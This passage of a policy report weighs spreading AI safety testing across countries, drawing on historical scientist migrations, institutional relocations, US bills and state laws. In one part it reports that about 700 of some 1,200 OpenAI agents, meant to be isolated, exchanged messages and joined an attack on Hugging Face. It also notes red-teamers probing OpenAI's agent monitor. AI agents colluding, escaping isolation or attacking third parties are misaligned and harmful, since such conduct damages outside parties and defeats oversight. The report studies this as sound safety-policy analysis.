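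A second office protects individual MATS fellows from a visa refusal, but the programme still depends on American law. MATS is registered as an American charity, so a hostile decision about its legal status or bank accounts could affect both offices.

### Moves in both directions

The careers of MATS alumni show how mobile AI safety researchers are. Marius Hobbhahn took part in the programme in 2022–23 with a mentor from Anthropic and now runs Apollo Research, which he founded in London. Joseph Bloom studied in Melbourne and leads work on model transparency at UK AISI. Naci Cankaya went from a physics degree in Aachen to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Jay Bailey returned to Australia after the programme and has also worked for UK AISI.

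MATS chose these people to advertise its programme, so they are not a representative sample. Several of the moves came before 2025 and had nothing to do with Trump. Still, the moves are evidence that one country can use skills learned in another. Apollo is a particularly good example, because Hobbhahn credits MATS with bringing its founders together.

The clearest large move since 2025 was towards the United States, when Geoffrey Irving and several colleagues left UK AISI for Resolution. Resolution also had offices outside the United States, so not everyone had to emigrate. There is no comparable public example of an American safety team moving abroad because of its government's policies.

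American jobs attract researchers for reasons that a change of government barely affects. In 2025 UK AISI advertised research posts at up to £145,000, about $190,000, while Anthropic often advertised research salaries starting above $300,000. American AI companies also have the most computing power and the newest models. A researcher who leaves Berkeley may lose daily contact with many of the people working on the same problem.

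Cuts to federal grants do little to offset this, because they affect university researchers more than company staff. So the people most likely to leave for political reasons are often academics, while the testers a foreign institute most needs tend to have well-paid job options in California.

### How a barrier can help London and harm the field

People the United States turns away can strengthen other centres. Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, found that multinational companies hired about 0.4 extra workers abroad for each H-1B visa they were refused, and the most international companies about 0.9. Technology companies may be doing the same now. Pavithran (2026), in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*, mentions that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and others are expanding in India.

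Glennon's result also means that most companies replaced fewer than half of the jobs abroad. The rest may have disappeared or gone to workers already in the United States. A London team owned by an American company also adds less protection than an independent one would.

An invented example shows both the gain and the loss. Suppose Berkeley has 40 safety researchers and London has 10, each producing one unit of work a year. Ten more want to join the Berkeley group but cannot get visas. Six go to London, where they each produce 0.8 units because they have less computing power and fewer colleagues. The other four leave the field.

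| | Berkeley | London | Total | Left if Berkeley's work stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten get visas | 50 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| None gets a visa | 40 | 14.8 | 54.8 | 14.8 |

The barrier makes London's output 48 per cent larger, which would be valuable after a political shock in the United States, but it reduces total output by nearly 9 per cent in an ordinary year. If p is the chance that all work in Berkeley stops, average output is 10 + 50(1 − p) with the visas and 14.8 + 40(1 − p) without them. The barrier therefore lowers average output unless p is above 0.52.

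A funder could get a better result by paying for good jobs in London before anyone is refused a visa. If the same six researchers chose those jobs and the other four went to Berkeley, total output would be 58.8 units, of which London would still produce 14.8. The British jobs would have to compete with American ones, but the four people whom the visa barrier would have driven out of the field would stay in it.

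## What happened when science moved under political pressure before

No American AI safety team has publicly moved abroad since 2025 because of its government's policies, so it is too early to know how well one could rebuild its work elsewhere. Better evidence comes from the past century, when governments drove out scientists, cut off their funding and forced whole institutions to move. Most of the scientists who left found somewhere to work, but replacing what their old institutions had done usually took years.

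### The Nazi dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933, a little over two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jews from the civil service, which included the universities. The law at first exempted some people, such as those who had fought in the First World War, but the government revoked the exemptions in 1935. By 1939 about a fifth of all German academics had lost their posts.

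In *Persecution and Escape*, Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2024) identified 1,370 dismissed academics of Jewish origin and traced 1,327 of them year by year using archives, shipping lists and obituaries. By January 1935, 52 per cent had emigrated. The share rose to 74 per cent by 1939 and 81 per cent by 1945, when 473 were in the United States and 246 in Britain. The Nazis killed about 6 per cent, directly or indirectly. These academics had far stronger reasons to leave than any American AI researcher has today, yet almost half were still in Germany nearly two years after the first dismissals.

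Academics were more likely to emigrate if their colleagues had already left. For each academic, Becker and colleagues counted how many people in the same subject and city had emigrated by January 1935. Ten more such contacts raised the chance of emigrating by 1939 by 5 percentage points. Well-connected people might have found it easier to leave anyway, so the economists also used the exemptions in the 1933 law, which made it partly luck whose colleagues lost their jobs first, and found a similar result.

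Richard Courant, a mathematician from Göttingen, was one of these contacts. He left in 1933, spent a year in Cambridge and then moved to New York University. He helped his former colleague Fritz John get a temporary post in Cambridge and later a permanent one in Kentucky. Early emigrants like Courant drew colleagues to the countries they had chosen. Contacts mattered most in the humanities and social sciences, where it is harder to judge a stranger from a list of publications.

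### What Germany lost and American chemistry gained

The German departments never fully made up for the scientists they lost, though they did recover from wartime bombing. Waldinger (2016) found in *Bombs, brains, and science* that losing 10 per cent of its scientists cut a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies), while losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment cut it by only 0.05.

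The lasting damage came because these departments later hired weaker scientists, as Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) note in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*. A department that loses its best people can therefore be worse decades later, even if it keeps its budget and fills every vacancy. Similarly, *War and Science in Ukraine* attributes the fall in Ukrainian research since the Russian invasion mainly to the loss of people, although 22 per cent of the top universities have suffered physical destruction.

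To find out what the United States gained, Moser and colleagues studied chemistry, where patents are a fairly good record of new ideas. The Nazis dismissed 93 of the 535 academic chemists at German and Austrian universities, and 26 of those 93 later worked in the United States. The 535 chemists held American patents in 166 categories, and the 26 emigrants held them in 60 of those. The economists separated these 60 categories from the rest and counted patents by American inventors in both groups, leaving out the emigrants' own.

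| Patent categories | Patents per category and year before 1933 | After 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patents by emigrants to the US | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| With patents by other German chemists only | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

American patenting grew much faster in the emigrants' fields, where the number of patents per category per year rose by about 108 more than in other fields. After the economists allowed for foreign patenting, the age of each field and agreements between firms to pool patents, the difference was 75, or 31 per cent of the average in the other fields. The published version, *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (2014), gives the same percentage.

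Because the emigrants might have joined fields that were about to grow, Moser and colleagues made a second estimate based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they had little reason to plan for an American career. This gave an increase of 71 per cent. The higher figure fits other evidence that prejudice kept emigrants out of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. The size of the effect is less certain than either percentage implies, because many of the single-year estimates lost statistical significance when the economists allowed for each field's earlier trend.

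The gain also came slowly, and was greatest in the 1950s and early 1960s, some twenty to thirty years after the dismissals. It came mainly from new inventors, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 categories, while established American inventors did not become more productive. The emigrants thus helped to build a larger field in another country, but too late to help a company that had relied on a particular German laboratory in 1932.

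Waldinger measured the loss inside German universities, and Moser and colleagues measured the gain among American inventors. Subtracting one from the other would not show whether the world ended up with more or less chemistry overall.

### The scholars whom rescue committees could not place

The Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars, founded in New York in 1933, gave American universities grants to employ refugees. According to the New York Public Library, which holds the committee's records, about 6,000 scholars and other professionals from across Europe appealed to it, and it helped 335 of them. *Celebrating Jewish American Heritage Month 2024* (2024), from the Institute of International Education, puts the number helped at about 400 and the money at more than $1.5 million. The institute's assistant director at the time, Edward R. Murrow, was a leading figure on the committee.

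Many of the others escaped without the committee's help. Researchers at Northeastern University identified 80 women scientists and mathematicians among the applicants. The committee supported only four, though many more reached the United States or another safe country, Smithsonian Magazine reported. The 6 per cent figure therefore measures how many posts the committee could fund and is a poor guide to how many scholars survived.

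Immigration rules made the shortage of academic posts worse. American law let an unlimited number of professors enter outside the national quotas, but only 944 people received these visas between 1933 and 1941. Laurel Leff, who wrote a book about the refugees American universities rejected, told Inside Higher Ed that strict requirements kept the number low. Applicants needed a university appointment of at least a year and had to have taught continuously for the previous two years. By the mid-1930s, anyone the Nazis had dismissed in 1933 who had not found another teaching job failed the second requirement. Universities also worried that young refugees would compete with Americans and that older ones would soon need pensions, and some refused to hire Jews at all.

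Institutions that had prepared took in far more people. By 1940 the New School for Social Research in New York had fifty displaced scholars on its faculty, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The school was willing to hire them and had a funder in the Rockefeller Foundation, which had worked with it since 1933. Istanbul also drew many scholars because Turkey was rebuilding its university in 1933 and needed professors. Becker and colleagues found that 51 of the dismissed academics were there at some point between 1934 and 1945, more than anywhere except Cambridge, which had 57.

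### Soviet scientists after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Soviet science lost much of its funding just as the barriers to leaving fell. Ganguli (2014), in *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge*, cites census estimates that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States in the 1990s. Arrivals jumped early in the decade and continued for several more years, according to the FREE Policy Brief (2014).

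Russia lost more research to emigration than the number of departing scientists would suggest. In *Who Leaves and Who Stays*, Ganguli studied more than 15,000 scientists who had published in leading Soviet journals just before the collapse. Those who emigrated were younger, more productive and more likely to be men than those who stayed. An AI safety institute that lost a tenth of its testers could lose well over a tenth of its ability to find dangers if the best testers had the most offers from abroad.

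The arrival of so many talented people both helped and harmed the countries that received them. Over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1991, many of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran examined the consequences in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Decades of isolation had led the two countries to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare American mathematicians who suddenly faced many new competitors with those who faced few.

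American mathematicians in the Soviet specialities became less productive after 1992. They were less likely to write an outstanding paper and more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The total output of American mathematics stayed about the same because the Soviet emigrants' own work made up for the loss. The emigrants' students did better than other students at the same universities, but the students of Americans in those specialities did worse, and their losses outweighed the gain.

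Borjas and Doran attribute much of this to competition for limited university posts and journal space. The emigrants brought new ideas but no funding for more posts, so a university with one vacancy could hire a Russian only by turning away an American.

This study and the one on chemistry are more compatible than they look. Established American researchers did not become more productive in either discipline. Chemistry grew because newcomers joined the emigrants' fields, and companies could employ them. Mathematicians depended more on universities, whose hiring budgets did not rise just because more good candidates had arrived. A government that hopes to gain from another country's losses therefore needs to pay for additional posts.

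### The American limits on stem-cell funding

The American restrictions on stem-cell research are closer to the present situation, because the government withdrew its support without banning the work. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. The administration said more than 60 lines would qualify, but only about 20 became available to researchers. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money if they kept that work separate from their federal grants.

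Some stem-cell researchers left the United States. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, moved to Cambridge, England, in 2001. The American share of papers on human embryonic stem cells fell from about a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004, according to a count by Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick. The field was so small that a few dozen papers could change these shares considerably. American research could also have grown while its share fell, because other countries' research was growing too.

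The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated that American scientists produced 35 to 40 per cent less than they would have without the restrictions, but that most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Scientists at elite American universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners led the recovery. International collaboration thus let American scientists continue their work without emigrating, though it mainly helped those who already had good connections.

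Private and state money helped too. In 2004 Douglas Melton's laboratory at Harvard announced 17 new cell lines, which it had created without federal funds and offered to other researchers. That November, Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research over about ten years. Lawsuits held up the main bond sales until 2007. The state found temporary money for some grants before then, but its full programme began roughly six years after Bush's decision and less than two years before President Obama reversed it.

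California's programme was a hedge in the strict sense, because it responded to the federal restrictions. It also kept researchers in the same country, near their colleagues and laboratories. But it could work only because federal law still allowed the research. In June 2026, a state could have paid AI testers but not lifted the export directive that barred foreign testers from Anthropic's models.

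### Two institutions that moved

Moving a whole institution in principle keeps its staff and procedures together. Central European University, which the financier George Soros founded in 1991, offered American-accredited degrees in Budapest. In April 2017 the Hungarian parliament passed a law that allowed this only if the university had a campus in the United States and the two countries signed an agreement. The university opened teaching facilities in New York State, but the Hungarian government would not sign the agreement.

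In December 2018 the university announced that it would move its American degrees to Vienna, and new students began there in autumn 2019, about two and a half years after the law passed. Students who had already started could finish in Budapest, so the university had to run two sites for a time. In October 2020, after the university had moved, the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary had broken EU law.

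The university had advantages that a testing institute might lack, including a wealthy founder and a host city that wanted it. It taught mainly social sciences and humanities, which require libraries and classrooms more than laboratories. Austria could accredit its degrees, and the university needed no permission from Hungary to teach the same courses in Vienna.

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses new drugs for the EU, is a better comparison for a testing body. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the agency and its roughly 900 staff had to leave London. In November 2017 the other member states' vote ended in a tie between Amsterdam and Milan, and they chose Amsterdam by drawing lots. The agency moved in March 2019 and worked in a temporary building until its new headquarters opened the following January.

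The choice of city strongly affected how many staff were willing to move. When the agency surveyed its staff before the decision, most said they would follow it to the most popular candidate cities, but fewer than 30 per cent would go to some of the others. Amsterdam was among the popular ones, but in August 2018 the agency still said it expected to lose about 30 per cent of its staff, partly because Dutch employment rules did not allow it to keep many people on short-term contracts.

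The agency protected its assessments of new medicines by cutting back other work. It held fewer meetings, postponed guidelines and stopped publishing clinical trial data on newly assessed medicines. It made an exception for Covid-19 medicines in 2020 but did not restart wider publication until 2023. An AI safety institute that had to move would probably also keep testing models and put off public reports.

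British experts had also led many of the agency's assessments. Before the move, the agency transferred responsibility for more than 370 medicines from British regulators to those of other countries. It could do so because the national regulators already worked under the same rules and shared their files. This was the most successful substitution among these cases, and it depended on more than a decade of cooperation before the political shock.

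### What helped people and institutions to move

Every successful move relied on a host with jobs to fill. A sympathetic government was not enough, as the 944 American professors' visas show. People can come to Britain on a Global Talent visa without a job offer, but they still need a salary once they arrive.

Money helped most when the host had it before researchers needed it. The New School could hire quickly because it already had a partnership with a foundation. California had to win a referendum and several court cases first. An institute could prepare to take in foreign testers by agreeing with a donor in advance on the number of posts and the conditions for releasing the money.

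It also helped if knowledge was easy to move. Chemists could carry much of theirs in their heads, and drug regulators could send files to colleagues who understood them. Much AI testing is portable in the same way. A tester who has learned to get the best performance out of a model can use that skill in London, and institutes that share the Inspect software can exchange their test code.

But the most sensitive knowledge is often the hardest to move. American testers could not legally take classified tests for biological weapons to Tokyo. A departing team also could not take its security clearances or its agreements with developers, so a new host would have to build its own working relationship with OpenAI or Anthropic.

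### How far the comparison holds for AI safety

The historical cases are a better guide to research on open-weight models, evaluation methods and theory than to pre-deployment testing. Universities in many countries could give a refugee chemist a laboratory, but pre-deployment testers need an unreleased model, which only its developer can provide. A tester who moves abroad may find it harder to get access, as the case of Mythos 5.1 showed.

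AI also changes too quickly for an institute to move at the usual speed. The European Medicines Agency left London about 15 months after the EU chose Amsterdam as its new home. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 less than three months apart. At that pace, it would release about five more versions while an institute made a similar move. The American restrictions of 2026 lasted only weeks, so only a foreign team that was already working could have covered the gap.

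In other ways AI safety should be easier to relocate. The American centre had about 60 staff, compared with 900 at the medicines agency and more than 1,300 dismissed academics in Germany. If 20 of the centre's testers wanted to leave, hiring them all would increase the British institute's technical staff by less than a fifth. They would need secure computers but would have no laboratory equipment to ship. Japan is the nearest present equivalent to Istanbul in 1933, because it plans to expand its institute.

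The lesson from Soviet mathematics applies mainly to junior researchers, because training programmes such as MATS already have far more applicants than places. If a British institute filled its existing vacancies with experienced Americans, its tests would probably improve, but some British graduates would lose their chance to enter the field. Experienced testers are much scarcer, and a host that created new posts for them could avoid most of this displacement. Judging by the evidence from chemistry, newcomers would then follow these testers into the field, though perhaps only after several years.

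Early movers would strongly influence where everyone else went. If AI researchers behave like the academics Becker and colleagues studied, a few respected testers in London or Tokyo could do more to attract their former colleagues than a general recruitment campaign. But the same influence can work against spreading institutions across countries. The best-known recent move, Geoffrey Irving's, was from London to Berkeley.

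## What spreading costs, and other ways to protect capacity

The fifth premise of the argument for spreading institutions is that the protection outweighs its drawbacks. Not all of a foreign institute's budget counts as a drawback, because the institute also does useful work in years when nothing goes wrong elsewhere. The main drawbacks are the loss of work that testers could only do together and any hostility that foreign oversight provokes in Washington. Governments and donors could also protect some capacity where it already is, for instance with a law that secures the American centre.

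### The costs of several sites

A new institute would have to recruit partly from existing ones, because opening another site does not create more testers. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR, which struggles to hire enough researchers, has only about 30 people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that even the British institute could overstretch its technical staff if it also funded research or led the use of AI in public services.

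Institutes can save staff by specialising, but complete specialisation removes the protection that spreading provides. Suppose three institutes cover six kinds of test, and each kind needs ten specialists. If every institute does all six, they need 180 specialists. If each institute does two kinds that the others don't, they need only 60, but a shock to one institute ends two kinds of test. A compromise is for each kind of test to have ten specialists at one institute and three at another who know it well enough to rebuild the team, which takes 78 people.

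Repeated tests also use up developers' time and patience. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information so it could assess the risks from their internal AI agents. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), staff at each company put substantial effort into a process with no established template. If all ten members of the International Network made the same request, some companies would probably refuse. Institutes could accept one another's results and repeat only a sample of the tests, which would still catch some mistakes.

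Every site also has to protect what developers give it. If a developer has sent a model without safeguards, a thief could get something more dangerous than the public version. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a large amount of its computing credit. Other attempts followed in May, including one to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security (METR, 2026).

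If each site had an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent with two sites and 23 per cent with five. Testers can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises, so the model never leaves the building, but this makes distance a bigger problem. When METR investigated an incident at OpenAI in summer 2026, its team made three visits in under three weeks, two of them at OpenAI's later invitation, which would have been harder for a team from Tokyo. Foreign institutes could post a few people near the developers, but those people would need American visas.

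The risk of American retaliation is harder to estimate. The American centre has orders to resist foreign rules that burden American companies, so an institute that tests models by agreement should be a less likely target than a regulator. But the White House's September 2026 request to withhold models affected the British institute, which is not a regulator. The request is only weak evidence of retaliation, because the stated reason was security.

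### A law to protect the American centre

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would give the American centre the statutory mandate it lacks. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, argued in January 2026 that it was unhealthy for every new administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that Congress should put the centre into law.

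The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June (Roll Call, 2026). But the same committee passed an earlier Obernolte bill to authorise the institute in 2024 (FedScoop, *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*), and that bill never became law. By 17 September 2026, none of the summer's AI bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte said Congress could combine them for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If H.R. 9363 does not become law before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

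The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version of 22 June, would keep the centre inside NIST and have it test models for risks to national and economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Developers would still take part voluntarily. The government could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual pay rules, which would help with recruitment. The director would join White House discussions of AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council.

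The bill authorises $20 million a year for the 2027 to 2032 fiscal years, twice the centre's current appropriation. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still decide each year how much to provide. The earlier draft of a wider AI law had authorised $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Transformer reported that a House rule kept the committee from going above $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum, so the new Democratic majority may be more generous.

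Such a law would make it harder to close the centre or end its weapons tests, but it would have prevented little of what went wrong in 2026. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no protection against dismissal, so the White House could still have removed Collin Burns after four days. Publication would be optional, so the centre's silence since June would have been lawful. The president could still ignore the centre's findings or move its senior officials to the White House. The law would expire five years after enactment, so if Congress passed it in 2027, it would need renewal under the next president.

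Congress could require the centre to publish summaries of its tests, but might find it harder to protect the director from dismissal. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

A bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November would instead require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This would secure access for American testers but do less for outsiders, because an intelligence agency has little reason to publish what it finds.

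### State laws on frontier developers

American states can keep regulating AI developers when the federal government loses interest, much as California funded stem-cell research after President Bush restricted federal funding for it. California, New York and Illinois all have safety laws for frontier developers. California's requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anyone abroad can read these plans, but they are the developers' own accounts and cannot replace outside tests.

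The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws. None of these attempts has produced a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

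States may give way to political pressure even if the federal government lacks the power to force them. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah senator that a bill on frontier developers was "unfixable". The bill had passed a committee of the state's lower house without dissent but died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it. Colorado replaced its AI law while facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, before any court had ruled.

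The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would set federal requirements for transparency, incident reports and outside audits, and would stop states from adding their own. One national law could cover developers everywhere, but if a later administration stopped enforcing it, the states could not fill the gap. In November Trahan proposed a change that would let stricter state laws stand.

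Trahan's version would protect capacity better, but it may not pass. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, too few to override a presidential veto on their own.

Technology companies object that following many sets of rules is expensive, particularly for small firms. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, warned that some services might withdraw from states with difficult rules. This objection is weaker against frontier laws than against AI laws in general. The FRONTIER Act, for example, applies only to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, which few small firms could afford.

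### Independent evaluators

Private groups can investigate AI incidents in detail without a government mandate, as METR did after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test in July 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The report came out in August, when the American centre was publishing no assessments.

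OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate and had the right to remove confidential information from the report. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. It admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its wording, though it stood by its findings. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied more.

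Such visits may become more common. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These promises are useful, but a company can withdraw them. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and had found new weaknesses. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists most of its recent model evaluations as partnerships with developers. The exception is a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models, done without company involvement.

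The Federation of American Scientists wants to make evaluators less dependent on the companies they examine. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Companies could then no longer choose a lenient auditor. But the clearinghouse would be a new single point of failure, because a hostile administration could use it to pressure many evaluators at once.

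Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He was promoting his own bill, but he is probably right about the most sensitive tests for biological weapons. Private groups are a better substitute for the centre's public reports on how AI agents behave.

### Published methods and open tools

Anyone with a copy of Inspect, the British institute's free software, can keep using it if the institute closes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest it could become the standard tool for public bodies, nonprofits and companies, which would reduce costs for new testing firms.

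Tests go out of date much faster than software. The Zero Energy simulation is already too easy for the newest models, so institutes need people who can build harder tests. Developers can also train models on published tests, and nobody can safely publish the most sensitive questions about biological weapons. If several countries rely on Inspect, an error in it could distort results in all of them at once.

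### How the measures compare

The table gives rough judgements of how much useful testing or public information each measure would preserve after four kinds of American decision. "Blocked access" means an order or request that keeps unreleased models from foreigners, as in June and September 2026.

| Measure | Changed mandate | Lost money | Closed borders | Blocked access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading over countries | Strong | Partial | Strong | Weak |
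| Federal law (H.R. 9363) | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| State laws | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Independent evaluators | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Open methods and tools | Partial | Partial | Strong | Weak |

**Changed mandate.** A US president cannot rewrite a British institute's mandate or tell METR what to study. H.R. 9363 would set the American centre's main duties in law but would not protect its director or require it to publish. State laws would still require developers to report, but reports cannot replace tests, and the federal government is trying to weaken those laws. Open tools let other people repeat an abandoned test, but nobody has to.

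Institutions face different risks of losing money. British taxes pay for the British institute, but many research groups abroad depend on American donors. H.R. 9363 would permit spending but not guarantee it. Developers pay most of the cost of complying with state laws, so federal cuts would not end their legal duties, although a state could lose broadband money. METR relies mainly on donations, which federal cuts do not affect but donors can withdraw. Existing software is free to copy, but developing new tests requires paid staff.

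A team in London can keep working when the United States refuses visas, and it can hire some of the people who are refused. People can also share code across borders without visas. H.R. 9363 would allow staff exchanges with foreign institutes, but visiting staff would still need visas, which state governments cannot issue. METR is in Berkeley, so its foreign recruits also need US visas.

**Blocked access.** Spreading institutes across countries helps least when access is blocked, because the foreign institutes are the ones that lose access to the models. American testers could continue, so a secure federal centre and independent evaluators would help. They get only a partial rating because developers can refuse to take part and the centre can keep its results secret. Foreign institutes could still read the safety plans that state laws require, but neither those plans nor Inspect would let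 them test a model they cannot access.

An institute abroad paired with an evaluator in the United States is therefore better than two bodies of either kind. If the US government kept a new model from the British institute, METR could run the institute's tests in Berkeley and publish the results, provided the developer agreed.

### A cheaper partial hedge

A government or donor could get much of this protection without paying for a worldwide network. Britain is the cheapest place for a strong second site because it has already paid the fixed costs of its institute. Japan's institute could eventually serve as another site.

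Agreements to share staff and results would make the second site more useful. The American and British institutes could build on their existing memorandum, since the House Science Committee bill would allow exchanges of staff and information with institutes in countries the United States does not class as adversaries. British testers who had spent six months at the American centre could take over some of its work more easily. An agreement would give more protection if it also named who would take over each test.

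Donors could also set aside a reserve to hire testers after a political shock. Paying 20 people £145,000 each, the top salary the British institute advertised for research posts in 2025, would cost £2.9 million for a year, before other employment costs. Five-year British visas for all 20 would add about £119,000. The total would be less than 5 per cent of the British institute's annual budget. Donors would spend the money only after a shock, so in other years the main cost would be the grants the reserve could otherwise have funded.

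The host could help likely recruits collect the evidence they need for a visa under Britain's Global Talent route. The reserve and the visa preparation are illustrations, not published proposals from a government or donor. Neither would give the recruits access to an unreleased American model. Woodward and Rogoyski propose an access guarantee between governments, which would address that problem more directly.
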